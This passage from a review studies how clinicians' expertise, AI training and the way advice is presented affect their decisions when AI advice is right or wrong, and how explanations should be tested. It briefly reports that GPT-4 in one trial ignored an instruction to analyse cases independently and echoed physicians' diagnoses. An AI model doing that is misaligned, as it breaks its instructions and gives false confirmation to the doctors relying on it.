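The researchers did not compare the results with readings made without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so these figures do not measure losses caused by the AI. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the others. The experiment shows that expertise improved the final decision but not how, because the experienced radiologists may have scored higher on these mammograms by resisting the advice more or by being better at reading mammograms.

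Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, controlled for case difficulty by making two versions of each case, one with a reasonable AI estimate of cancer risk and one with a wrong estimate. They gave 15 invented breast cases to 20 doctors training in radiology, and each doctor saw only one version of each case. Half of the doctors were in their first three years of training, and the rest were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging.

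The early trainees recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with reasonable estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones. When the patient had cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Wrong estimates made almost no difference to the advanced trainees, whose accuracy across all cases was 90.7% with reasonable estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the advanced trainees' median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 when the estimate was reasonable and 1 when it was wrong. The early trainees' median fell only from 4 to 3. They seem to have noticed something odd, but not clearly enough to overrule the estimate.

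This is good evidence that a few years of relevant training can protect doctors from wrong advice, although each group had only ten people. The conditions also favoured expertise. The doctors read written descriptions of the images, so someone who knew the rules could often work out the answer without recognising a faint abnormality. The wrong estimates were far off, by at least 33 percentage points. Expertise might protect less when an estimate is only slightly wrong, or when doctors have to interpret the images themselves.

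Training also seems to matter in autism diagnosis, where clinicians have no image to read. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians were 62.5% accurate when the software was right and 40.0% accurate when it was wrong. Right and wrong advice affected trainees differently from fully trained clinicians. Clinicians' confidence did not rise or fall with the software's accuracy.

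### Doctors who are expert in something else

An experienced doctor can have little expertise in the task the AI assists with. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared radiologists with physicians from other specialties. Some physicians received diagnostic advice with the abnormality marked on the X-ray, and others received only the advice. The non-radiologists benefited considerably when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI and the abnormality was marked.

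All of the advice in that experiment was correct, so anything that persuaded physicians to follow it would have raised their accuracy. The result shows that non-specialists have more to gain from good advice, but not whether the marks would have helped them reject bad advice or made them accept more of it.

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* found a similarly large benefit among emergency medicine specialists looking for air around the lung. AI improved their results by 42.6 percentage points in subtle cases. The paper concludes that experience is not a sufficient safeguard against missing such cases. The result may show, more specifically, that experience in emergency medicine does not make someone an expert at finding faint signs on a radiograph. The paper also warns that the doctors who gain most from a correct alert may be harmed most by an incorrect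 one. That follows if both effects occur because a doctor who cannot read the image well has little except the alert to go on.

### Why years of experience predict so little

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024) analysed 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest radiographs, with and without an AI's predictions. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited from the AI, and radiologists who performed worse on their own did not consistently benefit more. The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered much more than these characteristics.

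This does not necessarily contradict the mammography results, because an average benefit combines the effects of right and wrong advice. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time. A novice radiologist gains 10 points when it is right and loses 20 when it is wrong, so her average gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. An expert gains 5 points when it is right and loses nothing when it is wrong, so she also gains 4 points on average. Comparing only the averages would show no effect of expertise, even though wrong advice harms only the novice.

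Years in practice are also a crude measure of skill. A radiologist may have spent 20 years reading mostly brain scans. And everyone in the study was a radiologist, so the differences in expertise were much smaller than those between a radiologist and an emergency doctor. The study tested predictions without explanations, but experience also didn't predict which of Nicolson's ten clinicians benefited from explanations.

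### Does training in AI help?

Teaching general knowledge of AI takes much less time than teaching radiology. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch has suggested teaching users how a system reasons as one way to reduce automation bias. The trial in Pakistan described in the previous section shows that such teaching is not enough by itself.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which all the physicians had first completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. Those given suggestions with planted errors still scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, after adjustment (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared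 with 90.5% in the other group.

Those averages include the half of the cases that had no planted errors. If the errors in the other half did not lower accuracy in these cases, the misled physicians' preferred diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the altered cases. Some physicians did not consult ChatGPT at all, so the effect on those who read the wrong suggestions was probably larger.

The trial shows that doctors can still make errors by following AI advice after 20 hours of teaching about the limits of language models, even when they are free to ignore the advice. It cannot show that the course failed, because it had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

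Training may have more effect on how much doctors gain from good advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan with similar training worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. In Goh's trial of American physicians, who had no such training, access to GPT-4 added only two points. Training may not explain the difference between the trials, because the American comparison group had already scored 74% and had much less room to improve. Everyone in the Pakistani trial had been trained, so it did not test the effect of training itself.

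General training may do little to prevent errors, partly because doctors can know that AI makes mistakes without knowing which advice is wrong. If the AI is usually right, a course that only made doctors reject more of its advice, whether right or wrong, would lower the combined accuracy of doctor and AI.

More specific knowledge could make doctors' doubts more selective. A doctor who knows that a pneumonia model performs badly on patients over 80 can check those patients more carefully without changing how she treats others. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians trained in AI scored 7.6 points higher when each suggestion came with a rating of its likely accuracy, which suggests that trained physicians can still benefit from help with individual cases.

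Another possibility is to teach doctors to read explanations. They could practise on heat maps that highlight bone or text markers, and on persuasive written reasoning for a wrong diagnosis. The physicians in the Pakistani trials learned a related but broader skill, evaluating a model's output. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise. To test whether practice with explanations works, researchers would need to randomly assign some clinicians to it and compare how clinicians with and without the practice respond to right and wrong advice.

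### When expertise protects

A clinician's expertise protects patients from wrong AI advice when the clinician could have reached the right answer alone, has the evidence for it, and considers that evidence before settling on the AI's answer. The advanced trainees in breast imaging met the first two conditions because they knew the rules and the written reports contained the findings. The primary care physicians mostly did not meet the first condition because they could not identify the rashes from a photograph.

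Training in AI can help with the third condition by giving a clinician reasons to keep looking. In the equation for *q*, it can raise relative self-reliance but not unaided accuracy. A physician who recognises 11.5% of rashes will not recognise more of them because she understands neural networks. But that understanding can help her notice that she has no independent basis for accepting the AI's diagnosis and refer the patient to a dermatologist.

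Expertise can also make clinicians' decisions worse when the AI is right. The clinicians in the kidney trial, most of them specialists, often kept a wrong first answer when GPT-5's answer was correct. An explanation written to make novices more cautious would not suit them.

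## How can an explanation be tested when its users differ?

If an explanation helps specialists and misleads trainees, a test on specialists reveals little about its effect on trainees, and an average over both groups may describe neither. Many researchers never test their explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability (0.7%) included a study with people. Their keyword search probably missed some of these studies, but the share would still be small if the true number were several times higher.

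### Three levels of testing

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes three levels of testing for explanations: automatic measures, simple tasks with lay people, and real tasks with the intended users. Each level costs more than the one before but is closer to how people will use the explanation.

An automatic measure scores an explanation by a formula, for instance by how few factors it lists or how closely it reproduces the model's behaviour. One such test randomises a network's weights to see whether its heat maps change. Doshi-Velez and Kim think automatic measures work best once experiments with people have shown that a type of explanation is useful. In practice, researchers often use only automatic measures. *Explainability in action* scored explanations of healthcare models on fidelity, simplicity, robustness and similar qualities,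 and left tests with clinicians to future work. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a review of work on biomedical imaging and sensing, found no study that had formally tested whether explanations improve users' trust or decisions. An automatic score is also the same for every reader, so it can't show whether an explanation helps one group and harms another.

Researchers can test explanations by giving lay people simple tasks, such as choosing the better of two explanations or using one to predict the model's output. They can recruit hundreds of lay people cheaply, which suits general questions such as which format people understand fastest. But someone who can predict that a model will output "pneumonia" may not know whether the patient has it. Lay people may also respond differently from clinicians, as they seemed to do with the written explanations in Xu's dermatology experiments.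 Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people, and seven of the 22 also simulated the AI.

Experiments in which the intended clinicians make decisions on real tasks give the best evidence. *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification* had clinicians evaluate heat maps of retinal scans, but did not directly test how the maps affected their decisions. Even a good experiment covers only the people who took part. Doshi-Velez and Kim list the user's expertise and available time among the factors that may change what makes a good explanation, and they ask researchers to match their claims to their tests. An experiment with radiologists would therefore support a claim about radiologists, but not necessarily about other clinicians.

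### Why there is no single effect

Suppose an explanation raises specialists' accuracy by 6 percentage points and lowers trainees' accuracy by 6. If *s* is the share of specialists among the users, then:

average effect = *s* × 6 − (1 − *s*) × 6

| Share of specialists | Average effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20% | −3.6 points |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | +3.6 points |

Three hospitals could test this explanation, and one could find it harmful, another useless and the third helpful. Each would be right about its own staff. Larger studies would not resolve the disagreement, because it comes from differences between the staff rather than from chance. A developer who recruits mostly specialists would get a favourable result without doing anything dishonest.

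The 6 points also depend on how often the AI is right. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and the explanation adds 3 points to *p*, the accuracy with right advice, in both groups. It raises *q*, the accuracy with wrong advice, by 13 points for specialists and lowers it by 27 for trainees. Specialists gain 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 13 = 6 points overall, and trainees lose 6, because 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 27 = −6. If a new version of the AI is right 90% of the time and everyone responds to it as before, specialists gain 4 points and trainees neither gain nor lose on average, although the explanation still lowers trainees' accuracy by 27 points when the advice is wrong.

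A study should therefore report the change in *p* and *q* for each group. A hospital can then estimate the effect from its own mix of staff and the AI's accuracy on its own patients.

### How many clinicians does a test need?

A difference in an explanation's effect between groups is usually much harder to detect than its average effect. Suppose an experiment has *N* clinicians, half specialists and half trainees, and a random half of each group sees the explanation. Suppose also that individual accuracy scores have a standard deviation σ of 15 points, which is plausible for a score based on 20 cases.

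To estimate the average effect, researchers subtract one average from another, each based on *N*/2 clinicians. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is √(σ² ÷ (*N*/2) + σ² ÷ (*N*/2)), or 2σ/√*N*. To estimate how much the effect differs between specialists and trainees, they need four averages, each based on only *N*/4 clinicians, and the standard error is 4σ/√*N*. As *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains, an experiment has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors. That gives:

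clinicians needed to detect the average effect = (2.8 × 2σ ÷ average effect)²

clinicians needed to detect the difference = (2.8 × 4σ ÷ difference between groups)²

| Effect on specialists | Effect on trainees | Clinicians needed to detect the average effect | Clinicians needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +7.5 | +4.5 | 196 | 3,136 |
| +9 | +3 | 196 | 784 |
| +12 | 0 | 196 | 196 |
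| +6 | −6 | no number is enough | 196 |

An experiment needs four times as many clinicians to detect a difference between groups as to detect an average effect of the same size, and 16 times as many if the difference is half as large. In simulated trials reported in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001) also found that the sample had to be four times as large when the difference equalled the average effect, and at least 100 times as large when the difference was less than a fifth of that effect.

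A difference between groups is easier to detect when an explanation helps one group and harms the other by the same amount. Detecting it would take 196 clinicians (last row), as many as a study would need to detect a gain of 6 points shared by everyone. But a study of that size is only large enough to show that the groups differ. To show with the same power that the explanation harms trainees, researchers would need 196 trainees. If specialists made up only a fifth of the participants, detecting the difference would take about 306 clinicians, because the small group of specialists would give an imprecise estimate.

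Most existing studies are smaller than this. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, and the 45 clinical studies it reviewed had a median of 86.

Testing each group of users separately can wrongly suggest that an explanation works only for, say, specialists, because one group's result can easily reach statistical significance while the other's just misses it. Researchers may be tempted to do this when they have too few participants. Brookes and colleagues simulated trials in which the groups did not differ. Separate tests still suggested a difference in 7% to 66% of the trials, depending on whether the treatment had an overall effect, while a direct test of the difference did so in the expected 5%.

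Small studies also exaggerate the differences they do find. If a study has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference, the estimates that reach statistical significance will average more than three times the true size. A large difference between novices and experts in a small experiment is therefore probably an overestimate, even if the difference is real.

### Faults that recur

Adding participants does not fix an experiment that never separates good advice from bad. Only 13 of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues separated them. Experiments that include wrong advice often include very little of it. In the ChestAId experiment, for example, the advice was wrong in two of the eight cases. A clinician who sees two wrong suggestions can score only 0%, 50% or 100% on them. If her true *q* is 40%, chance alone gives her score a standard deviation of 35 percentage points with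 two wrong suggestions and 15 with ten.

Another fault is to test explanations that experts have improved, such as the boxes that radiologists drew for ChestAId. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) contains a subtler version. The researchers built a model that recommended insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and listed the factors behind each dose using a relative of SHAP that also credits pairs of factors. Three specialists reviewed the lists, and the researchers added constraints until the lists agreed with medical knowledge. The share of the experts' top three factors that appeared among the software's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%.

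In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3, and his blood glucose after lunch had then risen. The original explanation listed this combination as a reason to lower the next dose, which makes no medical sense. The constrained version listed it as a reason to raise the dose. But the constraints changed the explanation, not the model. If the model did treat the rise in glucose as a reason to give less insulin, the correction hid a dangerous fault from the doctor. Changing explanations to match expert opinion makes them more plausible but possibly less faithful to the model.

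An experiment that varies the explanation can also change the advice. In Spitzer's study, GPT-4 gave the radiologists slightly better diagnoses in one format than in another. Researchers can avoid this by generating each diagnosis once and presenting it in every format.

He and colleagues included a stage that many studies lack, in which clinicians saw the advice without an explanation. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, and three specialists provided the reference doses.

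| | No AI | Recommended dose | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Without the middle stage, the explainable system would have seemed to reduce the error by 0.25 units. About half of that reduction came with the dose alone, and the further improvement with the explanation was not statistically significant. Some of that further improvement may have come from practice, because everyone saw the explanations last.

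Judged by the confidence scores, the explanation was a clear success, but its effect on the doses was uncertain. Self-reports can therefore be misleading as an outcome. Clinicians' opinions are still a common outcome in this field, and they feature heavily in the imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed. Jackson and colleagues found that only five of their 45 studies measured attitudes, decisions and performance together. Researchers need all three measures to find out why an explanation failed.

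Participants may also misunderstand what counts as a good decision. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that reported flaws in people's judgement. Only ten had given participants enough information to work out the best decision, even in principle. Suppose researchers count a missed cancer and a needless scan as equal errors but don't tell the participants. A specialist who orders many scans because she considers a missed cancer far worse would score badly. The study might then report a difference in skill between specialists and trainees when the two groups only had different priorities.

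### A design that separates the effects

A better experiment would independently vary whether the advice is correct, what explanation comes with it and how expert the user is. Researchers could choose 40 past cases with confirmed diagnoses, 28 in which a real model's advice was right and 12 in which it was wrong. Each specialist or trainee would see some cases with the advice alone, some with the model's real explanation added and some with a deliberately faulty explanation added. The researchers would rotate these versions so that every case appears equally often in each version within each group, and they would randomise the order.

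Before the main test, the clinicians would diagnose a separate set of cases without AI. Their accuracy on those cases would measure task expertise better than job titles or years in practice. The researchers would also tell them how common each disease is in the main test, how often the AI is right and how each kind of error affects the score. Before collecting any data, the researchers would commit to testing directly whether the explanation affects specialists and trainees differently.

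The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Advice alone | Real explanation | Faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, right advice (*p*) | 90% | 92% | 84% |
| Specialists, wrong advice (*q*) | 50% | 62% | 54% |
| Trainees, right advice (*p*) | 84% | 90% | 90% |
| Trainees, wrong advice (*q*) | 30% | 20% | 20% |

These specialists respond to what the explanation says. The real one helps them catch errors, and the faulty one makes them doubt correct advice. The trainees follow the advice more often whenever it comes with an explanation, whatever the explanation says. This raises their accuracy by 6 points when the advice is right and lowers it by 10 points when the advice is wrong. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, their overall accuracy would still rise by 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 points. Without testing the faulty version, researchers would conclude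 that the explanation had helped trainees understand the advice, although a nonsensical one would have raised their accuracy just as much.

### Explanations that are wrong on purpose

He and colleagues tried a control of this kind in ten cases. They shuffled the factors and their contributions to produce explanations that made no medical sense, and experts checked that none happened to describe a rare but real situation. They kept the recommended dose the same and didn't tell the clinicians about the change. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for the four junior clinicians, who had one to three years of experience.

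The researchers conclude that poor explanations can do harm. That is plausible, but the test was small. Its measure of benefit also combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so some of the apparent harm may have been a loss of confidence. A doctor who sees absurd reasons for a dose is right to doubt it, even if the dose is good. The junior clinicians may have been the most confused, or may have paid the most attention to the explanations.

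Shuffling makes an explanation both unfaithful and implausible. To find out whether clinicians can recognise an unfaithful explanation that looks plausible, researchers would need to show them one, such as the explanation for another patient with the same diagnosis.

The mere presence of an explanation can improve people's decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) re-analyses an experiment in which lay people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with help from an AI. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), while highlighting words at random raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). The AI was much better than people at this task, so anything that persuaded them to follow it would have improved their accuracy.

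Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend using explanations written by people as an upper benchmark. If a specialist's own reasons for the same advice do not help trainees catch errors, a better algorithm for explaining the model probably won't either. Expert explanations like those in the ChestAId experiment can serve as this benchmark, as long as nobody presents the result as a test of the software.

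### Comparing decisions with the best possible

An accuracy of 80% may be excellent on hard cases and poor on easy ones. Decision theory compares a clinician's accuracy with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* uses this comparison to separate two reasons for poor results. A clinician may follow the AI too often or too rarely, which causes reliance loss, or follow it in the wrong cases, which causes discrimination loss.

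Suppose a doctor and an AI read the same 100 radiographs. They agree on 60, and 57 of those shared readings are correct. They disagree on the other 40.

| Disagreements | Number | AI right | Doctor right | Doctor follows the AI in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp images | 25 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Blurred images | 15 | 3 | 12 | 10 |

The AI alone would get 57 + 23 = 80 right, and the doctor alone 57 + 17 = 74. An ideal decision-maker would notice that the AI does badly on blurred images, so she would follow it on the 25 sharp ones and keep her own answer on the rest, getting 57 + 20 + 12 = 89 right.

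The doctor follows the AI 30 times instead of 25. If the ideal decision-maker also had to follow it 30 times, the five extra images would be blurred ones, and 86 decisions would be right. The difference between 89 and 86 is the reliance loss. The doctor gets 80 right, assuming she picks at random among the sharp images and among the blurred ones. The difference between 86 and 80 is the discrimination loss.

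Two-thirds of her loss therefore comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. If she followed it only 25 times but chose those cases as badly as she does now, she would get 79 right, one fewer than now. She needs to learn that the AI fails on blurred images, and an explanation could help by showing her this.

The paper that introduced the framework re-analyzed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The original paper had suggested that explanations did not help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The re-analysis confirmed that people relied on it too much, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. In another experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's had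 less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss. An intervention can therefore bring people closer to the right level of reliance without making them better at spotting errors.

Guo and colleagues extend the approach to explanations, and their analysis suggests why users differ. Software calculates an explanation from the model's inputs and output, so an ideal reader who has both, and knows how they relate to the disease, learns nothing new from it. An explanation can improve decisions only by helping people use information they would otherwise miss, and a specialist misses different things from a trainee.

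Guo and colleagues therefore propose measuring what people miss before testing any explanation. Researchers first record users' decisions without the explanation, then calculate how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with the same information. Guo and colleagues apply this to biopsy decisions based on hospital records and chest radiographs. Using the patient's information perfectly would improve the score by about a quarter over knowing only how common the disease is. Four kinds of explanation, including LIME, SHAP and similar cases, added little on their own to the information already reflected in the human decisions. Most of any benefit would have to come from helping doctors read the radiograph better. This example illustrates the method but does not test the explanations, because no clinician saw one and the researchers inferred the human decisions from written radiology reports.

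The value of the advice itself also depends on who uses it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines an AI's value to a particular person as what it adds to her own knowledge, so a more accurate model may be no more useful to her if it has improved only at what she already does well. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), each of five chest X-ray models contained information that radiologists' reports lacked, and vice versa. Repeating the calculation with emergency doctors' decisions in place of the reports would probably give a larger value for the same models.

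These benchmarks need a known right answer, which sepsis doses don't have, and a score for each kind of error, which doctors may dispute. Every radiograph is also different, so a computer can memorise the cases and make the ideal decision-maker look perfect. Researchers avoid this by grouping similar cases, but this can make the best possible result look worse than it is.

### Cost and realism

Few developers can recruit 784 clinicians. They need far fewer if each clinician reads some cases with the explanation and others without it, because lasting differences in skill then cancel out. Suppose chance on 20 cases would alone produce a standard deviation of 10 points, and differences in skill raise it to 15. If each clinician reads 20 cases with the explanation and 20 without it, and the explanation has the same effect on everyone within a group, about 175 clinicians are enough to detect a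 6-point difference in that effect between groups.

A developer can also narrow the claim. If the product is only for emergency doctors, the study doesn't need to compare them with radiologists. Hullman and colleagues recommend simulating an experiment before recruiting participants. The simulation can show that the experiment includes too few cases, or that even ideal use of the information would barely improve the decisions.

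A harder objection is that the model may have changed by the time the study ends. Researchers can use the old values of *p* and *q* to recalculate the overall effect for a more accurate version, but only if its remaining errors are of the same kind. If the new version makes fewer obvious errors but just as many subtle ones, clinicians will catch a smaller share of its errors. A smaller follow-up test, made up mostly of cases the new version gets wrong, would show whether the old results still hold.

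Planting many errors also makes an experiment less realistic. Clinicians who know that 30% of the advice is wrong will probably check it more carefully than they would check advice from a product that is right 95% of the time, so the experiment may overestimate *q*. Researchers could measure this effect by varying the share of wrong advice between groups. Comparisons between explanations may be less affected, since clinicians would be equally wary of each one, but some explanations might work only when clinicians are already wary.

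A trial with real patients avoids this problem but measures *q* poorly. An AI that is right 95% of the time gives wrong advice for only 50 of 1,000 patients. If trainees see a fifth of those 50, and half of the trainees' patients are in the group with explanations, trainees see wrong advice with an explanation in about five cases.

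## Which ways of presenting advice lead to better decisions?

Researchers have tested several ways of presenting AI advice, some with clinicians and some only with lay people, and few have worked as intended. Each is based on an assumption about why clinicians rely on AI badly. For example, a doctor may be asked for her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's, because its answer might otherwise influence her. She may also be shown how often the AI is right about similar patients, because she might not be able to tell where it is weak.

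### Committing to an answer first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if physicians get AI advice before or after giving their own answers. They set up a version of GPT-4 to give its own diagnoses, list where these agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 American physicians in the trial, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using their usual reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise their answers.

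Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the AI's advice first (a gain of 9.9 points, confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 82% when they saw it second (a gain of 6.8 points, 4.0 to 9.6). The difference between the two orders was not significant, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which are the answers most likely to affect a patient.

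The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI second, so their gain includes any benefit of looking at the case again.

These physicians may also have gained less because the AI had seen their answers. The researchers had told it to analyse each case independently, but it apparently did not. Its list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses in 48% of the 29 cases where it had seen them, compared with 3% of 29 matching cases where it had not. When the AI repeats a doctor's diagnoses, it adds little, and the doctor may mistake the repetition for confirmation. Developers could avoid this by giving the model only the case until it has produced its own list.

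In Goh's earlier trial, which used the same cases, access to ordinary GPT-4 added only two points. Everett and colleagues credit their redesign for the larger gains. That is plausible, partly because they showed physicians how to paste in the whole case. But their participants also had more practice with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters when clinicians see AI advice. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers afterwards. They took no longer, but they found the AI less useful. Committing first seems to have made them stick to their own answers instead of the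 AI's. There was weak evidence of the same effect among physicians in Xu's dermatology experiment.

Following the AI less often does not in itself improve decisions. On yes-or-no questions, a doctor who becomes equally less likely to follow right and wrong advice loses accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Asking doctors for their own answer before they see the AI's still has other benefits. Participants in Schaffernak's experiments trusted a doctor more if she made her own assessment first, and recording her answer makes it possible to tell whether the AI changed her mind.

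In an emergency, a doctor may have no time to record a first answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 trauma clinicians, who had limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Clinicians made more correct decisions with a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone was not significantly better than no AI, but it was not significantly worse than the summary with a recommendation either. The recommendation appeared at the end, when many clinicians had already made an initial decision, so they could use it as a check. A real patient's information keeps changing, so it is harder to choose when to show a recommendation.

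### Showing how reliable the advice is

A doctor in one of the previous section's examples could have beaten the AI if she had known that it did badly on blurred images. She could not have learned this from the AI's overall accuracy, but she might have learned it from the AI's accuracy on similar images.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 272 American lay people. They used details such as education and working hours to judge whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right about 32 of the 40. To estimate its accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a second model to sort cases into groups, then calculated how often the AI was right in each group.

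| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| AI's answer and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. They also scored slightly more than the 80% they would have got by always following the AI.

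The extra information correctly indicated that the AI was less reliable than usual for four of its eight errors. In those cases, the last two groups followed the AI less often than people who saw only its answer. For the other four errors, the extra information wrongly suggested that the AI was reliable, and both groups followed the AI more often than people who saw only its answer.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article about the same study, recommends the similar-case figure for physicians and calls it especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results give little support for this. People who saw the figure accepted more of the AI's confident errors than people who saw only its answer, and did not differ significantly from people who saw its confidence. The participants also learned after every answer whether they were right, which clinicians seldom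 do.

The closest evidence from clinicians is the trial of behavioural nudges described earlier, in which ratings of each suggestion's likely accuracy improved physicians' scores. A hospital that wanted to show the AI's accuracy on similar patients would need enough patients with confirmed diagnoses to estimate it reliably. If the AI was right about 16 of 20 similar patients, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

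### Giving clinicians something to compare

To find the right answer when the AI may be wrong, a clinician needs evidence she can check, which a warning alone does not provide. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested comparison images as such evidence. If the AI suggests fluid around the lung, the software shows four radiographs in which physicians have confirmed that condition, and the doctor judges whether her patient's image resembles them. The images illustrate the condition rather than explain how the model reached its answer, so they cannot misrepresent its reasoning.

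The 69 physicians in the study, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest radiographs, three in each version of the display. The AI was correct on two-thirds of them.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and comparison images | 69% | 27% | 55% |

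The last column applies the formula from the first section. Comparison images did not help physicians catch errors. When the AI was right, physicians scored 5 points higher with comparison images than with the plain diagnosis, but this difference could be chance because each figure has a margin of error of at least 12 points. Physicians who accepted every suggestion would have scored 67%.

When the AI was wrong, physicians were about as accurate as they were without it, and Solomon and colleagues suggest that they relied on their own expertise. But without AI, physicians diagnosed only 24% of these radiographs correctly, so there were few correct diagnoses that wrong advice could have changed.

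All four images show the disease the AI suggested, so they can't show how another disease would differ. Adding images of the main alternative might help, but the experiment did not test this.

Comparing images also takes effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without the AI. For a radiologist, studying four more radiographs may take more effort than reading the original one.

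### Splitting the advice by data source

Some AI systems combine several kinds of data, such as a scan, blood tests and a patient's history. Showing the AI's assessment from each source separately could help a doctor who knows that one source is unreliable, for instance because the patient moved during the scan. Mishra and colleagues tested the general idea with 240 lay people in Germany and Austria, who judged whether used cars were fairly priced or overpriced. An AI assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Half of the participants saw only the combined assessment, and half saw all three.

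| | Combined assessment only | All three assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and specifications agree: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Photographs and specifications agree: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Photographs and specifications disagree: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Photographs and specifications disagree: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When the separate assessments agreed, seeing them made people follow the combined advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy on these cars rose by 3.8 points, but only because the AI was right on 75% of them. Agreement was weak evidence that the advice was right, because the same model had made both assessments and could make the same mistake in both.

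Seeing the assessments changed almost nothing when they disagreed. This may have been reasonable, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its assessments agreed or not. In a hospital, disagreement might be a sign that the AI is less reliable, and a doctor might know which source to believe. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict and stating what the conflict means for the AI's reliability. That would avoid false reassurance, but their experiment did not test it.

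### Advice during a consultation

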